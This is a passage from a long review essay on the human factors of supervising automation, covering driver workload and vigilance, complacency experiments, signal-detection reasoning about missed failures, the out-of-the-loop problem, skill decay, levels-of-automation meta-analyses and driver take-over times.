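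There is hardly any comparable evidence for Level 3. Vasta and Biondi found only one study that compared Level 3 with manual driving on real roads. We would expect workload to be lower, since the car takes over the monitoring too, but this prediction rests only on the definition of Level 3.

### Longer drives

Fatigue from prolonged monitoring may not appear within ten minutes. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) reports an experiment in which people watched the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. Participants detected far fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the drive went on. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, much as people do in traditional vigilance experiments.

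The same researchers saw a similar decline in a later 40-minute simulation, with accuracy falling 7 to 21 percent, according to New Atlas. DeLucia thought this was most likely because people get used to the car driving and become complacent. Greenlee, in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), concluded that drivers are not staying alert as they need to and get worse with time.

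A complacent driver is presumably doing less work than the job requires, whereas the drivers in the 2018 experiment said that the job took a great deal of work. Complacency and high workload could still both be correct explanations, at different moments of a drive or for different drivers. Hazard detections would fall in either case, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations on their own.

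A decline over 40 minutes does not show that supervising is harder than driving, since drivers get tired too. In 2022, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton ran a simulator study, included in Vasta and Biondi's analysis, in which 26 students either drove or supervised for 40 minutes. The two groups' overall workload ratings did not differ, and the only difference was that those who drove by hand reported more physical demand. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference in mental demand, but the result suggests that a high workload rating for supervision does not by itself show that driving would have been easier.

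Other experiments suggest that as a drive gets longer, people who supervise report less workload than people who drive by hand, but react more slowly. Saxby and colleagues (2013) put people in a simulator for 10, 30 or 50 minutes. Those who drove by hand reported more workload than those who supervised, but only after 50 minutes. Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that, on a one-hour drive, people supervising began to respond more slowly than drivers after 40 minutes. One of the supervisors' brain rhythms also strengthened at about that time, which may indicate fatigue.

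The pattern also appears on the road. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive four cars with Level 2 systems. According to Vasta and Biondi's summary, the 71 drivers responded equally fast on average whether they drove manually or supervised the automation, but their responses slowed more over time when they were supervising.

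If supervisors come to feel less loaded than drivers while their responses get slower, drifting attention is a more natural explanation than overload. However, the 30 drivers in McDonnell's later study responded faster as the drive went on when they were supervising. They had not used driving automation before, so they may have been getting used to it.

Even these findings may not apply to ordinary driving. In a review, Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found that the tasks in driving experiments have little in common with those used to establish the vigilance decrement. They also found that simulator and road experiments differ greatly in their instructions and conditions.

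### The studies taken together

Vasta and Biondi combined 47 comparisons of workload from 26 groups of drivers, half of them on real roads. Because the original researchers had used different measures, they converted each result to a common scale, roughly

standardised difference = (workload when driving − workload when supervising) ÷ standard deviation

A positive number means that manual driving was more work. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small difference and 0.5 as a medium one. The average was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15. They conclude that manual driving and Level 2 supervision probably impose similar workloads.

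The interval is narrow enough to make a large average difference unlikely, but the average combines measures with opposite results. Ratings alone gave a difference of 0.23, meaning driving felt like slightly more work, though the interval just included zero. Behavioural measures, nearly all of them reaction times, gave −0.13, suggesting that supervising was slightly more work, and that interval excluded zero. Heart rate, brain activity and the other physiological measures showed no difference. People may feel somewhat relieved by the automation but also respond a little more slowly, which would bring the overall figure close to zero.

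The slowing is very small, and only two of the eight studies with behavioural measures found a significant difference on their own, one of them the Tesla experiment. The meta-analysis also showed signs of publication bias, so studies with no clear result may be missing from the literature. Vasta and Biondi see this as a further reason to doubt that the difference is real.

A side task made more difference to the ratings. When drivers had one in both modes, they rated driving as clearly more work than supervising, by 0.58. Without one, the difference was 0.06. This may be because automation frees some capacity that drivers notice only when they have another use for it.

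Drivers also tended to use this freedom, looking away from the road more when the car was steering. The increase was about half a standard deviation and showed no sign of publication bias. In simulators, they also spent much more time on activities such as texting, but the difference on real roads was too small to be reliable. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers do this to bring a low workload back up to a comfortable level, as someone might pick up a phone at a red light.

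This makes it hard to compare the two tasks fairly. Manual driving requires some attention, because a driver who stops paying attention soon leaves the lane, whereas a supervisor can stop for a long time before anything happens. A study that finds supervision easy may therefore have measured people who were doing only part of the job. Solís-Marcos and colleagues saw signs of this on the road in 2018. Owners of a partially automated Volvo took shorter glances at the road than newcomers did and looked longer at a side task, especially with the automation on. They made more errors on the side task with the automation on, even though they had more time to look at it.

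### Supervising several drones

Cars are a special case because most adults have practised driving for years and can do much of it without thinking. But one person could hardly fly several drones by hand. In a simulation of military surveillance, 131 psychology students each supervised four drones for two hours. Software planned the routes and suggested answers to two recurring tasks. In one, students counted the green diamonds on a map. In the other, they checked whether the software had marked the enemy tanks in a photograph and left out the friendly ones, which looked almost the same. The suggestions were right 87% of the time for roughly half of the students and 60% of the time for the others.

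Students with the better software rated their workload at 32 out of 100, and those with the worse software rated it at 40. The worse software was more work to supervise, presumably because there was more to correct. Both ratings are far below those from laboratory watch-keeping tasks, which suggests that monitoring is not always so demanding. The students had several small jobs to switch between, which may be easier to bear than staring at dots.

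Although their workload was low, the students' energy and interest fell sharply over the two hours. Those with the worse software checked the tanks about equally well for the first 45 minutes, did worse for the next hour, and then recovered in the last 15 minutes, when the map showed that the drones had nearly finished their routes. Renewed effort explains this recovery more easily than rest, since nobody had a break.

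On the tank task, the students accepted fewer of the software's suggestions as time went on. Researchers had expected tired people to accept more, since that would be easiest. One explanation is that checking suggestions had become an extra task, and the students saved effort by ignoring the software and judging the picture themselves. If so, a machine's advice can add to the supervisor's work even when following it would save some.

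The experiment had no group that worked without automation, so it doesn't show whether the software saved work overall. Its participants were also students, not trained operators.

### When supervision is the heavier job

The best evidence that supervising automation is more work than doing the task by hand comes from attentive drivers in busy traffic. These drivers still have to do most of the thinking that manual driving requires, such as noticing a car about to merge and guessing what it will do. The automation handles steering and speed, but experienced drivers control these almost automatically, so handing them over frees little mental capacity. Drivers also have to predict what the automation will do and decide whether to step in. Even so, the extra load seems small, judging by the reaction times.

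Supervision can also be more work when the person doesn't know the system or the system often needs correcting. Kim's less experienced drivers reported more workload than the others, and so did the students with the less reliable drone software. Some of the extra workload for newcomers should disappear with practice. It seems to have disappeared from the Tesla owners' ratings, but not from their reaction times in traffic.

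There is little evidence that supervising a familiar, reliable system on a quiet road is more work than driving by hand. The Tesla owners responded about as fast when supervising there as when driving, and rated the work at only 10 out of 100. The difficulty is more likely to be staying attentive over time, and a driver can fail at that while feeling hardly any load.

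## Why do people miss the failures of a reliable system?

A driver who stops watching a car that steers well usually has no accident, and each uneventful trip makes watching seem less necessary. Bainbridge expected that plant operators would likewise fail to monitor automation effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. She thought making them keep a log would not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Researchers call it complacency when a person checks an automated system less often than its risk of failure warrants. Experiments confirm that people miss many failures of automation they are used to, but researchers disagree about whether complacency is the right explanation.

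### Constant and variable reliability

The best-known experiments come from Raja Parasuraman's laboratory at the Catholic University of America. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. The main experiment, with 24 people, had already appeared in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992).

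Each person did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four gauges showing temperature and pressure, though a computer did most of this monitoring. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, a fault moved a pointer away from its normal position. If the computer detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it in four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press a key.

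In the first group, the automation's reliability (the share of faults it caught) stayed constant. It was 87.5% for half of the group, which left each person two faults to catch every ten minutes, and 56.25% for the other half, which left seven. In the second group, reliability switched between these two values every ten minutes, so both groups had the same average number of faults to catch. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

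In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. From then on, people with variable automation caught significantly more failures in every ten-minute block, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80%. Detection in the constant group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off to imitate a complete breakdown, and the constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group.

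The difference had no obvious trivial cause. Both groups had detected faults equally well when they practised without automation, responded equally fast, and did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks. The researchers had predicted the result from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first meet it, and keep that attitude as long as the device keeps behaving the same way.

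In this experiment, constant reliability lowered detection whether it was high or low. Within the constant group, people whose automation caught 87.5% of the faults did no worse than people whose automation caught 56.25%, which doesn't fit the usual summary that reliable automation makes people complacent. The subgroups were small, so a moderate effect of the level could have gone unnoticed. Both levels were also very poor by the standards of an autopilot, since even the better automation missed a fault every five minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit how well people cope with a breakdown when automation is 99% reliable or better, but they did not test this.

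People detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether reliability was constant or variable, so they could recognise a faulty pointer when they looked for one. With two other tasks on the screen, they presumably checked the gauges too rarely, and nothing drew their attention back because the green light stayed on. In a review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley list several factors that affect monitoring, including workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how conspicuously it displays its state.

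It is unclear where the variable group found the extra attention. If they looked at the gauges more often, we would expect them to do slightly worse on the joystick or fuel tasks. Perhaps those tasks left spare time that the constant group did not use for the gauges, or perhaps the scores were too coarse to show a small loss.

### A single failure

Real supervisors may wait months for a failure. Robert Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to this with a half-hour session in which the automation failed only once. People who also had manual tasks were less likely to notice the failure than people who only watched the same gauges. The failure was also easier to miss near the end of the session than near the beginning, as we would expect from the research on effort and fatigue during a watch.

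The design prevents people from learning from an earlier miss. This is realistic, since the first serious failure in a plant may also be the only one an operator ever sees. But each participant contributes just one success or one miss, so the results show how many people noticed the failure but not whether the rest never looked at the gauge or looked and thought it was normal.

Professionals also miss failures. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues (1998), pilots with about 440 hours of flying caught more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed the effect. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers a device that pointed out likely conflicts between aircraft several minutes in advance. Near the end of the simulation, the device failed to point out a conflict, and considerably fewer controllers noticed it than when they handled the traffic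 without the device.

### Why a careful judge misses rare failures

People miss some failures because they are looking elsewhere. A supervisor can also look straight at the evidence of a failure and reasonably decide that nothing is wrong, since the evidence is ambiguous and failures are rare. Signal detection theory shows how large an effect this caution can have.

Suppose a supervisor judges each case by a single quantity, such as how odd a reading looks. Oddness averages 0 for normal cases and 3 for failures, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, so the supervisor's sensitivity, d′, is 3. The two kinds of case overlap only a little, so the supervisor is good at telling them apart. The supervisor reports a failure whenever the oddness exceeds a cut-off, and we assume that a miss is as bad as a false alarm.

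A reading of oddness x is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely in a failure as in a normal case. The supervisor should report a failure only when this number exceeds the odds against a failure, (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the share of cases that are failures. Solving for x gives the best cut-off and the share of failures it catches:

cut-off = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

share of failures caught = Φ(d′ − cut-off)

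Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ gives the proportion of a normal curve that lies below a value. With d′ = 3, the results are:

| How common failures are | Best cut-off | Failures caught | Normal cases reported as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.03 | 49% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.80 | 21% | 0.007% |

The supervisor is equally attentive and equally able to tell failures from normal cases in all three rows. Letting half of the failures through makes sense because it reduces the total number of mistakes. In 10,000 cases with 100 failures, a supervisor who kept the first cut-off would miss 7 failures and raise about 660 false alarms. With the second cut-off, the supervisor would miss 51 failures but raise only 12 false alarms, making about a tenth as many mistakes overall.

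As the automation improves, its supervisor therefore catches a smaller share of its failures, even without becoming bored or careless, but fewer failures get through in total. In 100,000 cases, the supervisor would miss about 510 of 1,000 failures if 1 case in 100 were a failure, and about 80 of 100 if 1 in 1,000 were.

The figures depend heavily on the assumption that a false alarm is as harmful as a miss. If the harms differ, we multiply the odds against a failure by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the best supervisor again catches 93% of failures when 1 case in 100 is a failure, and 77% when 1 in 1,000 is. A pilot should accept many needless checks to avoid missing one fire. But if reporting a failure means shutting down a plant or taking a car out of automatic control in heavy traffic, false alarms also do serious harm, and the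 supervisor has more reason to hesitate before reporting one.

This kind of caution doesn't explain much of what happened with Parasuraman's gauges. If it did, people whose automation missed only two faults in ten minutes would have caught a smaller share of those faults than people whose automation missed seven, but they didn't. Adding a joystick task also should not have mattered so much if the difficulty lay in judging the pointers. Caution is a better explanation when a failure looks much like normal operation, for example when a sensor drifts slowly or software gives a wrong but plausible answer.

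### The dispute over the word complacency

The term "complacency" came into use to classify incidents. In the 1970s, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from pilots and controllers, defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In 1981, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener asked in the title of a conference paper whether the term was useful for air safety.

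It is hard to show that an operator's trust in automation was unjustified. Investigators know after an accident which gauge the pilot should have been watching, but the pilot had perhaps a dozen things to look at, and it was sensible to spend less time on one that had worked for years. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. Even someone who divides attention among several instruments in the best possible way will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when something fails. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal observer would check the automation, and then show that people check it less often.

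Parasuraman's results give some support to both sides. The constant group followed their instructions by concentrating on the joystick and the fuel, and nobody had told them how much a missed fault would matter. But the variable group received the same instructions and caught far more failures, without doing measurably worse on the other tasks. The constant group could apparently have done the same, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were already dividing their attention in the best way.

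Personality may also play a part. In an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues (2001), 40 undergraduates did the same three tasks, and those with high scores on a questionnaire about complacency were worse at monitoring the automation. They were also worse at the joystick task, so they had not simply moved their attention from monitoring to the joystick. Scores on the questionnaire correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday slips of attention and memory (0.71). The questionnaire may partly measure absent-mindedness, which has little to do with trusting a machine.

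### How often should people look?

In Parasuraman's task, a gauge fault that the automation missed disappeared after ten seconds. If one glance takes in all four gauges, someone who looks every ten seconds sees every fault, and looking more often gains nothing. Someone who looks every 30 seconds sees about a third of them. Looking every ten seconds means 60 glances in ten minutes, which would catch two faults with the more reliable automation and seven with the less reliable one. That is about one fault for every 30 glances, compared with one for every nine. Whether looking that often is optimal depends on how much harm an unnoticed fault does and how much each glance disturbs the other tasks.

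In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) modeled a flight simulation with one automated task. Their model scores each way of dividing attention, so researchers can compare what people did with the best strategy. In the model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is.

The rough calculation shows how this can happen. Each additional glance, up to one every ten seconds, has the same chance of revealing a fault. If that chance makes a glance worthwhile, the best policy is to look every ten seconds, whether the automation is good or bad. The best policy changes only when faults become so rare that a single glance is no longer worthwhile.

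When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than the others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient as they gained experience with good automation. The results therefore support Parasuraman's view that these people monitored badly, but count against complacency as the reason. They may have started with a poor strategy and slowly improved it. This conclusion depends on the penalties assigned in the model, and a different penalty for a missed fault could change the ideal strategy.

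Eye movements test complacency more directly than detection rates do, because they can show whether a person looked at the gauge during the fault. If people look less often than the ideal observer would, they can fairly be called complacent. If they look as often as they should but the fault occurs between two glances, they are unlucky. If they look at the faulty gauge and do nothing, looking more often might not help, and the cause could be caution or mind wandering.

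The ideal rate of looking is harder to work out when the pointers keep moving. John Senders proposed a standard from communication theory: to follow a moving pointer, an observer must look at least twice during each of its fastest swings. A pointer that can swing back and forth once in ten seconds therefore needs a glance every five seconds. When researchers repeated Senders's experiment with six dials, the results closely resembled his, but how likely people were to look at a dial also depended on where its pointer stood and how fast it was moving. This is sensible, because a pointer that was far from its limit a moment ago probably still is. Someone who seldom looks at a steady gauge may therefore be relying on what the last glance showed, and anyone who judged them only by counting glances would mistake this for neglect.

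In *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, Mumaw and Billman accept that eye tracking can show which instruments a pilot looked at and in what order, but argue that it is limited in what it reveals about awareness and understanding. A pilot may look at the airspeed without noticing that it is too low.

### When looking is not enough

All of these standards assume that a person who looks carefully can recognise a failure. This is true of a pointer on a gauge, but recognising a failure is harder with Bainbridge's computer, whose decisions nobody can check in real time. Displays that show the correct values help only a little. Bainbridge pointed out that operators won't watch such a display if the computer is very unlikely to fail, and that they still can't tell whether the computer generating the values is working.

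In the terms of the earlier example, such a supervisor has a low sensitivity. If d′ is 1 instead of 3, 1 case in 100 is a failure, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best cut-off catches fewer than 1 failure in 10,000. The supervisor would therefore do best to accept practically everything the machine does. An observer might well call this complacency, but paying closer attention to the same information would change almost nothing.

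Better information about when the machine is likely to be wrong could help. In another experiment from 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson found that people were more likely to miss the failures of highly reliable automation when nobody had explained why it behaved as it did. A supervisor who knows, for example, that a sensor becomes unreliable in icy weather can save most of the checking for icy days. This only works for weaknesses that someone has already discovered. The National Research Council notes that designers cannot foresee every situation in a complex system, which is one of the main reasons for keeping a human supervisor.

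## Why is it hard to take over after a failure?

After noticing a failure, the supervisor has to work out what state the system is in, find out what went wrong, choose a response and carry it out, sometimes within seconds. People who have been watching a machine do a task tend to be worse at this than people who have been doing the task themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, because the supervisor is no longer in the loop of acting, seeing the effect and acting again.

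In slides from 2000, the engineer Mica Endsley attributed the difficulty of taking over to poor awareness of both the automation and the system it controls, which makes a failure harder to detect and the situation harder to understand. She added that complex automation is itself difficult to understand. Driving researchers have used the term "out of the loop" more loosely, so Merat (2019), reporting for a working group from Europe, North America and Japan, proposed a stricter definition. A driver who has stopped steering but still watches the road is "on the loop", and one who has also stopped watching is "out of the loop".

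### Rebuilding the picture

Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over. Bainbridge explains that they needed this time to get a feel for what the process was doing. Besides taking in the current readings, they were building up predictions and decisions. The furnace controllers she studied, for instance, knew which furnace would change its demand next and what they would do about it.

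An operator who has only watched the automation may have seen all the readings without predicting what the plant would do next, because nobody needed those predictions. After a sudden failure, this operator needs time to check and think before drawing on a wider knowledge of the plant. A good display of current values helps only partly, because it doesn't show what to expect next.

Whether a person can take over after a failure depends partly on the speed of the process. Bainbridge would have the system shut itself down where that is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. A person can do this if the process can safely run on for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure becomes dangerous within a few seconds and without warning, even an operator who had been controlling the process by hand would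 have no useful picture of it, so the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide such a response and a failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge thinks they should not build the plant.

For failures that develop a little more slowly, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic. This requires frequent training on a realistic simulator, and designers who understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. Systems that lose function in steps can also give operators more time.

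### Diagnosing a fault and choosing a response

The operator also has to find the cause, which may not be a broken part. Shorrock and Straeter (2004), in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, a report for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, point out that components can each work as intended and still put the whole system in a dangerous state. Software, for example, can do exactly what its specification requires and still contribute to an accident if the specification is wrong for the situation. An operator who checks each component might then conclude that everything is fine.

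To choose a response to an unfamiliar fault, the operator needs to know how the process behaves. Bainbridge gives two reasons why someone who mainly monitors the automation may lack this knowledge. First, people find knowledge harder to recall when they rarely use it, and most of us would do badly in a school exam we once passed. Second, people develop this knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching without practical exercises doesn't replace it.

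Written procedures help with foreseen faults, but they can't cover every possibility, and companies expect the operator to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. She also thought that computer advice doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who follow someone else's steps react more slowly and less smoothly than people who can generate the steps themselves.

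These stages don't always happen in order. A driver may brake before understanding why the car swerved, and a plant operator may learn the cause of a fault by trying a correction. Acting first is sensible if one safe action suits almost any failure, but it is more dangerous when the right response to one fault makes another worse.

### How unused skill decays

Suppose an operator has correctly decided to raise the output of a process by a fixed amount. In studies that Bainbridge cites, an experienced operator brought the output to its new level quickly and smoothly, with very few actions. An inexperienced operator overshot and corrected too far, so the output oscillated around the target.

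Physical skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how far to move a control and when. An operator who was once expert may therefore be a beginner again after a long period of monitoring. He can no longer make the whole correction from experience, so he has to adjust the control in steps and wait to see the effect of each one. This would take a long time with a process as slow to respond as the paper machine.

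Loss of skill also makes diagnosis harder. If the process responds strangely, an operator who doubts his own skill can't easily tell whether the system is faulty or he has misjudged his control input. Having to correct his own mistakes as well as the original fault adds to his workload. Manual control is usually needed when something is already wrong, so Bainbridge argued that the person taking over should be more skilled and less heavily loaded than average.

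Her comparison between experts and novices shows what operators could lose if their skills decay, but not how quickly they would lose it. To measure that, researchers would need to test the same operators repeatedly after different periods without practice. The rate probably varies between skills. A pilot may remember how to hold an aircraft level long after losing the fine timing needed for a difficult landing.

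The first supervisors of an automated plant have usually run it by hand, and in 1983 Bainbridge worried that automated systems were relying on skills that later operators would never acquire. She suggested giving operators manual control for a short period each shift, or simulator practice where this was impractical. The best automation may need the most operator training, because ordinary work gives its operators the least practice.

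### An experiment with a failing navigator

Lost skill can't be the whole explanation, because the out-of-the-loop problem can appear within a single laboratory session. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions using rules drawn from human expertise. They varied how much control people kept, and measured how long people took to make the decisions themselves after the system failed.

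People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. People who had kept more control over the task generally had better situation awareness and recovered better. Intermediate levels of automation preserved some of this advantage. At an intermediate level, a program might suggest several routes and let the person choose, or choose one itself and let the person veto it.

Automation might reduce situation awareness because people may tire of watching, trust the machine too much, or receive less feedback from the controls. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason in their experiment was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who chooses a route has to compare distances and risks, and so remembers them, whereas a person who watches a program choose can read the same information without making those comparisons.

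Two features of the experiment support this explanation. Navigation was the only task, so people couldn't have neglected it for another, as may have happened with Parasuraman's gauges. The level of automation also made no reliable difference to their workload ratings, so overload is an unlikely reason for the slow decisions. But when the expert system failed, the people who had been navigating by hand had practised the task more recently, so some of their advantage may have come from practice and not from a better picture of the situation.

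The experiment encouraged interest in partial automation. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), research on levels of automation has mainly tried to reduce the risks of the monitoring person's low situation awareness. Endsley and Kaber also studied partial automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), using a task that changed as people worked on it, but their results were more mixed. More automation went with better situation awareness, higher workload ratings and hardly any change in performance after a failure.

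### Pooling the experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments to see whether there was a general pattern behind such mixed results. They expected more automation to improve performance while the automation worked, but to worsen performance when it failed. Wickens had named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

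Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked these from less to more, with manual control at the bottom. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given stage, such as analysing information, or if it also took over a later stage, such as choosing an action. The researchers then ranked the same degrees by performance, counting two as tied unless they differed significantly.

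For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. It is +1 if every increase in automation goes with an increase in the outcome, −1 if every increase goes with a decrease, and 0 if there is no consistent direction. The averages were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
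| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The signs match the expected trade-off, though the results for workload and situation awareness are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Endsley and Kiris's experiment was one of the clearer cases, with −0.84 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness. In three of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure, it had essentially no relation with the degree of automation, and in another there was a moderate relation in the opposite direction.

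Ranks show the direction of an effect but not its size. A designer can't tell from a correlation of −0.34 whether the operator of a highly automated system will need one extra second or one extra minute. Ranking also treats every non-significant difference as a tie, even though small experiments often fail to detect real differences. Onnasch and her colleagues chose this method because few of the original reports gave effect sizes.

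They found that the trade-off was much steeper when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Among the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so this figure is weak support for a general rule. They suggest that people remember a situation better when they choose the action themselves, much as they remember words better when they produce them than when they only read them. This is plausible and agrees with Endsley and Kiris's explanation.

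The pooled results also don't identify a best level of automation. Each increase seems to bring some benefit in routine work and some additional risk in a failure, so the choice depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm follows. If p is the share of cases in which it fails, an increase in automation is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × routine benefit > p × extra harm in a failure

Suppose increasing the degree of automation brings one unit of benefit in every routine case and does 50 units of extra harm in every failure. The total benefit outweighs the harm if the automation fails in fewer than 1 case in 51. If the extra harm is 50,000 units, as it might be in an aircraft, failures must be rarer than about 1 in 50,000. Designers seldom know the extra harm or the failure rate this precisely, but the comparison explains why a degree of automation that suits an office may not suit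 a cockpit.

### The dispute over professional operators

All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants, often on simplified tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear control rooms, doubted that the findings apply to complex work. Their doubts followed a long series of simulator experiments. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists studies going back to 1997.

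In an exchange with Endsley's collaborator David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, not just in degree. If he is right, a trend found in a simple laboratory task may not appear in a control room. Jamieson and Skraaning preferred to study realistic work first and derive design principles from the findings.

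Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the lumberjack effect with professional operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. Crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. Crews with more support handled the failure no worse and scored higher on the study's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

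Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who are proponents of the model, replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They objected that the support system had kept working when the valve failed. The model concerns failures of the automation itself, such as recommending a wrong step or becoming unavailable. A system that helps people manage a fault could well improve fault management as long as it keeps working.

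They also criticised the measurements. In the situation awareness test, operators identified which plant parameters were important, which partly measures their general knowledge of the plant. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it could neither show the complete trade-off nor rule it out. Each counterbalanced condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a moderate difference. The operators also rated their out-of-the-loop difficulty higher with more automation, as the model predicts.

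The objection about the valve seems right, but it only limits the finding. Supervisors often face a fault in the plant while their support system is still working, and the study gives some evidence that more automation does no harm in that case. The operators' ratings are harder to interpret, because people can feel out of the loop and still perform well. The Tesla owners showed a similar mismatch, rating supervision as easy but responding slowly in traffic.

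Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the 2014 analysis included few professional operators in realistic settings, and they do not settle how far the trade-off applies to them. In a better test, experienced crews would use different degrees of support over a long session, and the support would then fail without warning. The test would need to measure both routine work and recovery, preferably with enough crews to rule out a practically important effect.

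### How long drivers need

When a car can no longer steer itself, it typically sounds an alarm, and researchers measure how long the driver takes to respond, for example by braking or turning the wheel. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of such take-overs. The average time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds.

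Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing another visual task. They were faster in urgent situations, after a warning they could hear or feel, and if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Drivers who are in no hurry can take far longer. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took from about 2 to 26 seconds.

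An engineer who allowed drivers the average time would leave a large share of them too little. Suppose the median driver takes 2.5 seconds and the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The average is then about 2.8 seconds. The share of take-overs that come too late depends on the time allowed:

| Time allowed | Take-overs that come too late |
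|---|---|
| 2.8 seconds (the average) | 40% |
| 5 seconds | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% |

These figures come from an invented distribution. They show that a safety margin depends on the slowest drivers, and an average gives almost no information about them. Even in the last row, about 28 of every 10,000 take-overs would be late, and a large fleet could reach 10,000 take-overs quickly. To help engineers set a margin, researchers should therefore report the slowest 1% or 0.1% of responses, which requires far more drivers than most experiments have.

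Studies may stop timing a take-over before the driver understands the traffic around him. A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know that a motorcycle is approaching from behind, so a fast take-over isn't necessarily safe. Studies should also measure what the driver does next, such as checking the mirrors, braking too hard or steering into an occupied lane.

Drivers probably take over faster in most experiments than they would on an ordinary trip, because they expect something to happen and may face several take-overs in an hour. Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study could have the opposite bias because its drivers were unhurried, and a person who takes 20 seconds when nothing is wrong might take five in an emergency. Neither kind of experiment shows how someone would respond to the first failure after months of uneventful driving.

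A warning also spares the driver the step of noticing the failure. At Level 2, the car may leave its lane without any alarm. The time that matters for safety runs from the start of the failure, and a driver who is looking at a phone may use up all of it before beginning to take over.

### What air traffic controllers need in order to recover

Air traffic controllers can't stop the traffic while they work out what has failed. Shorrock and Straeter used earlier research and interviews with thirty people who work in European air traffic management to develop a method for predicting how well people would recover from an automation failure. An analyst using the method starts with the context and cause of a problem, then assesses its effects and how exposed the traffic is to them, and finally follows the recovery to its outcome.

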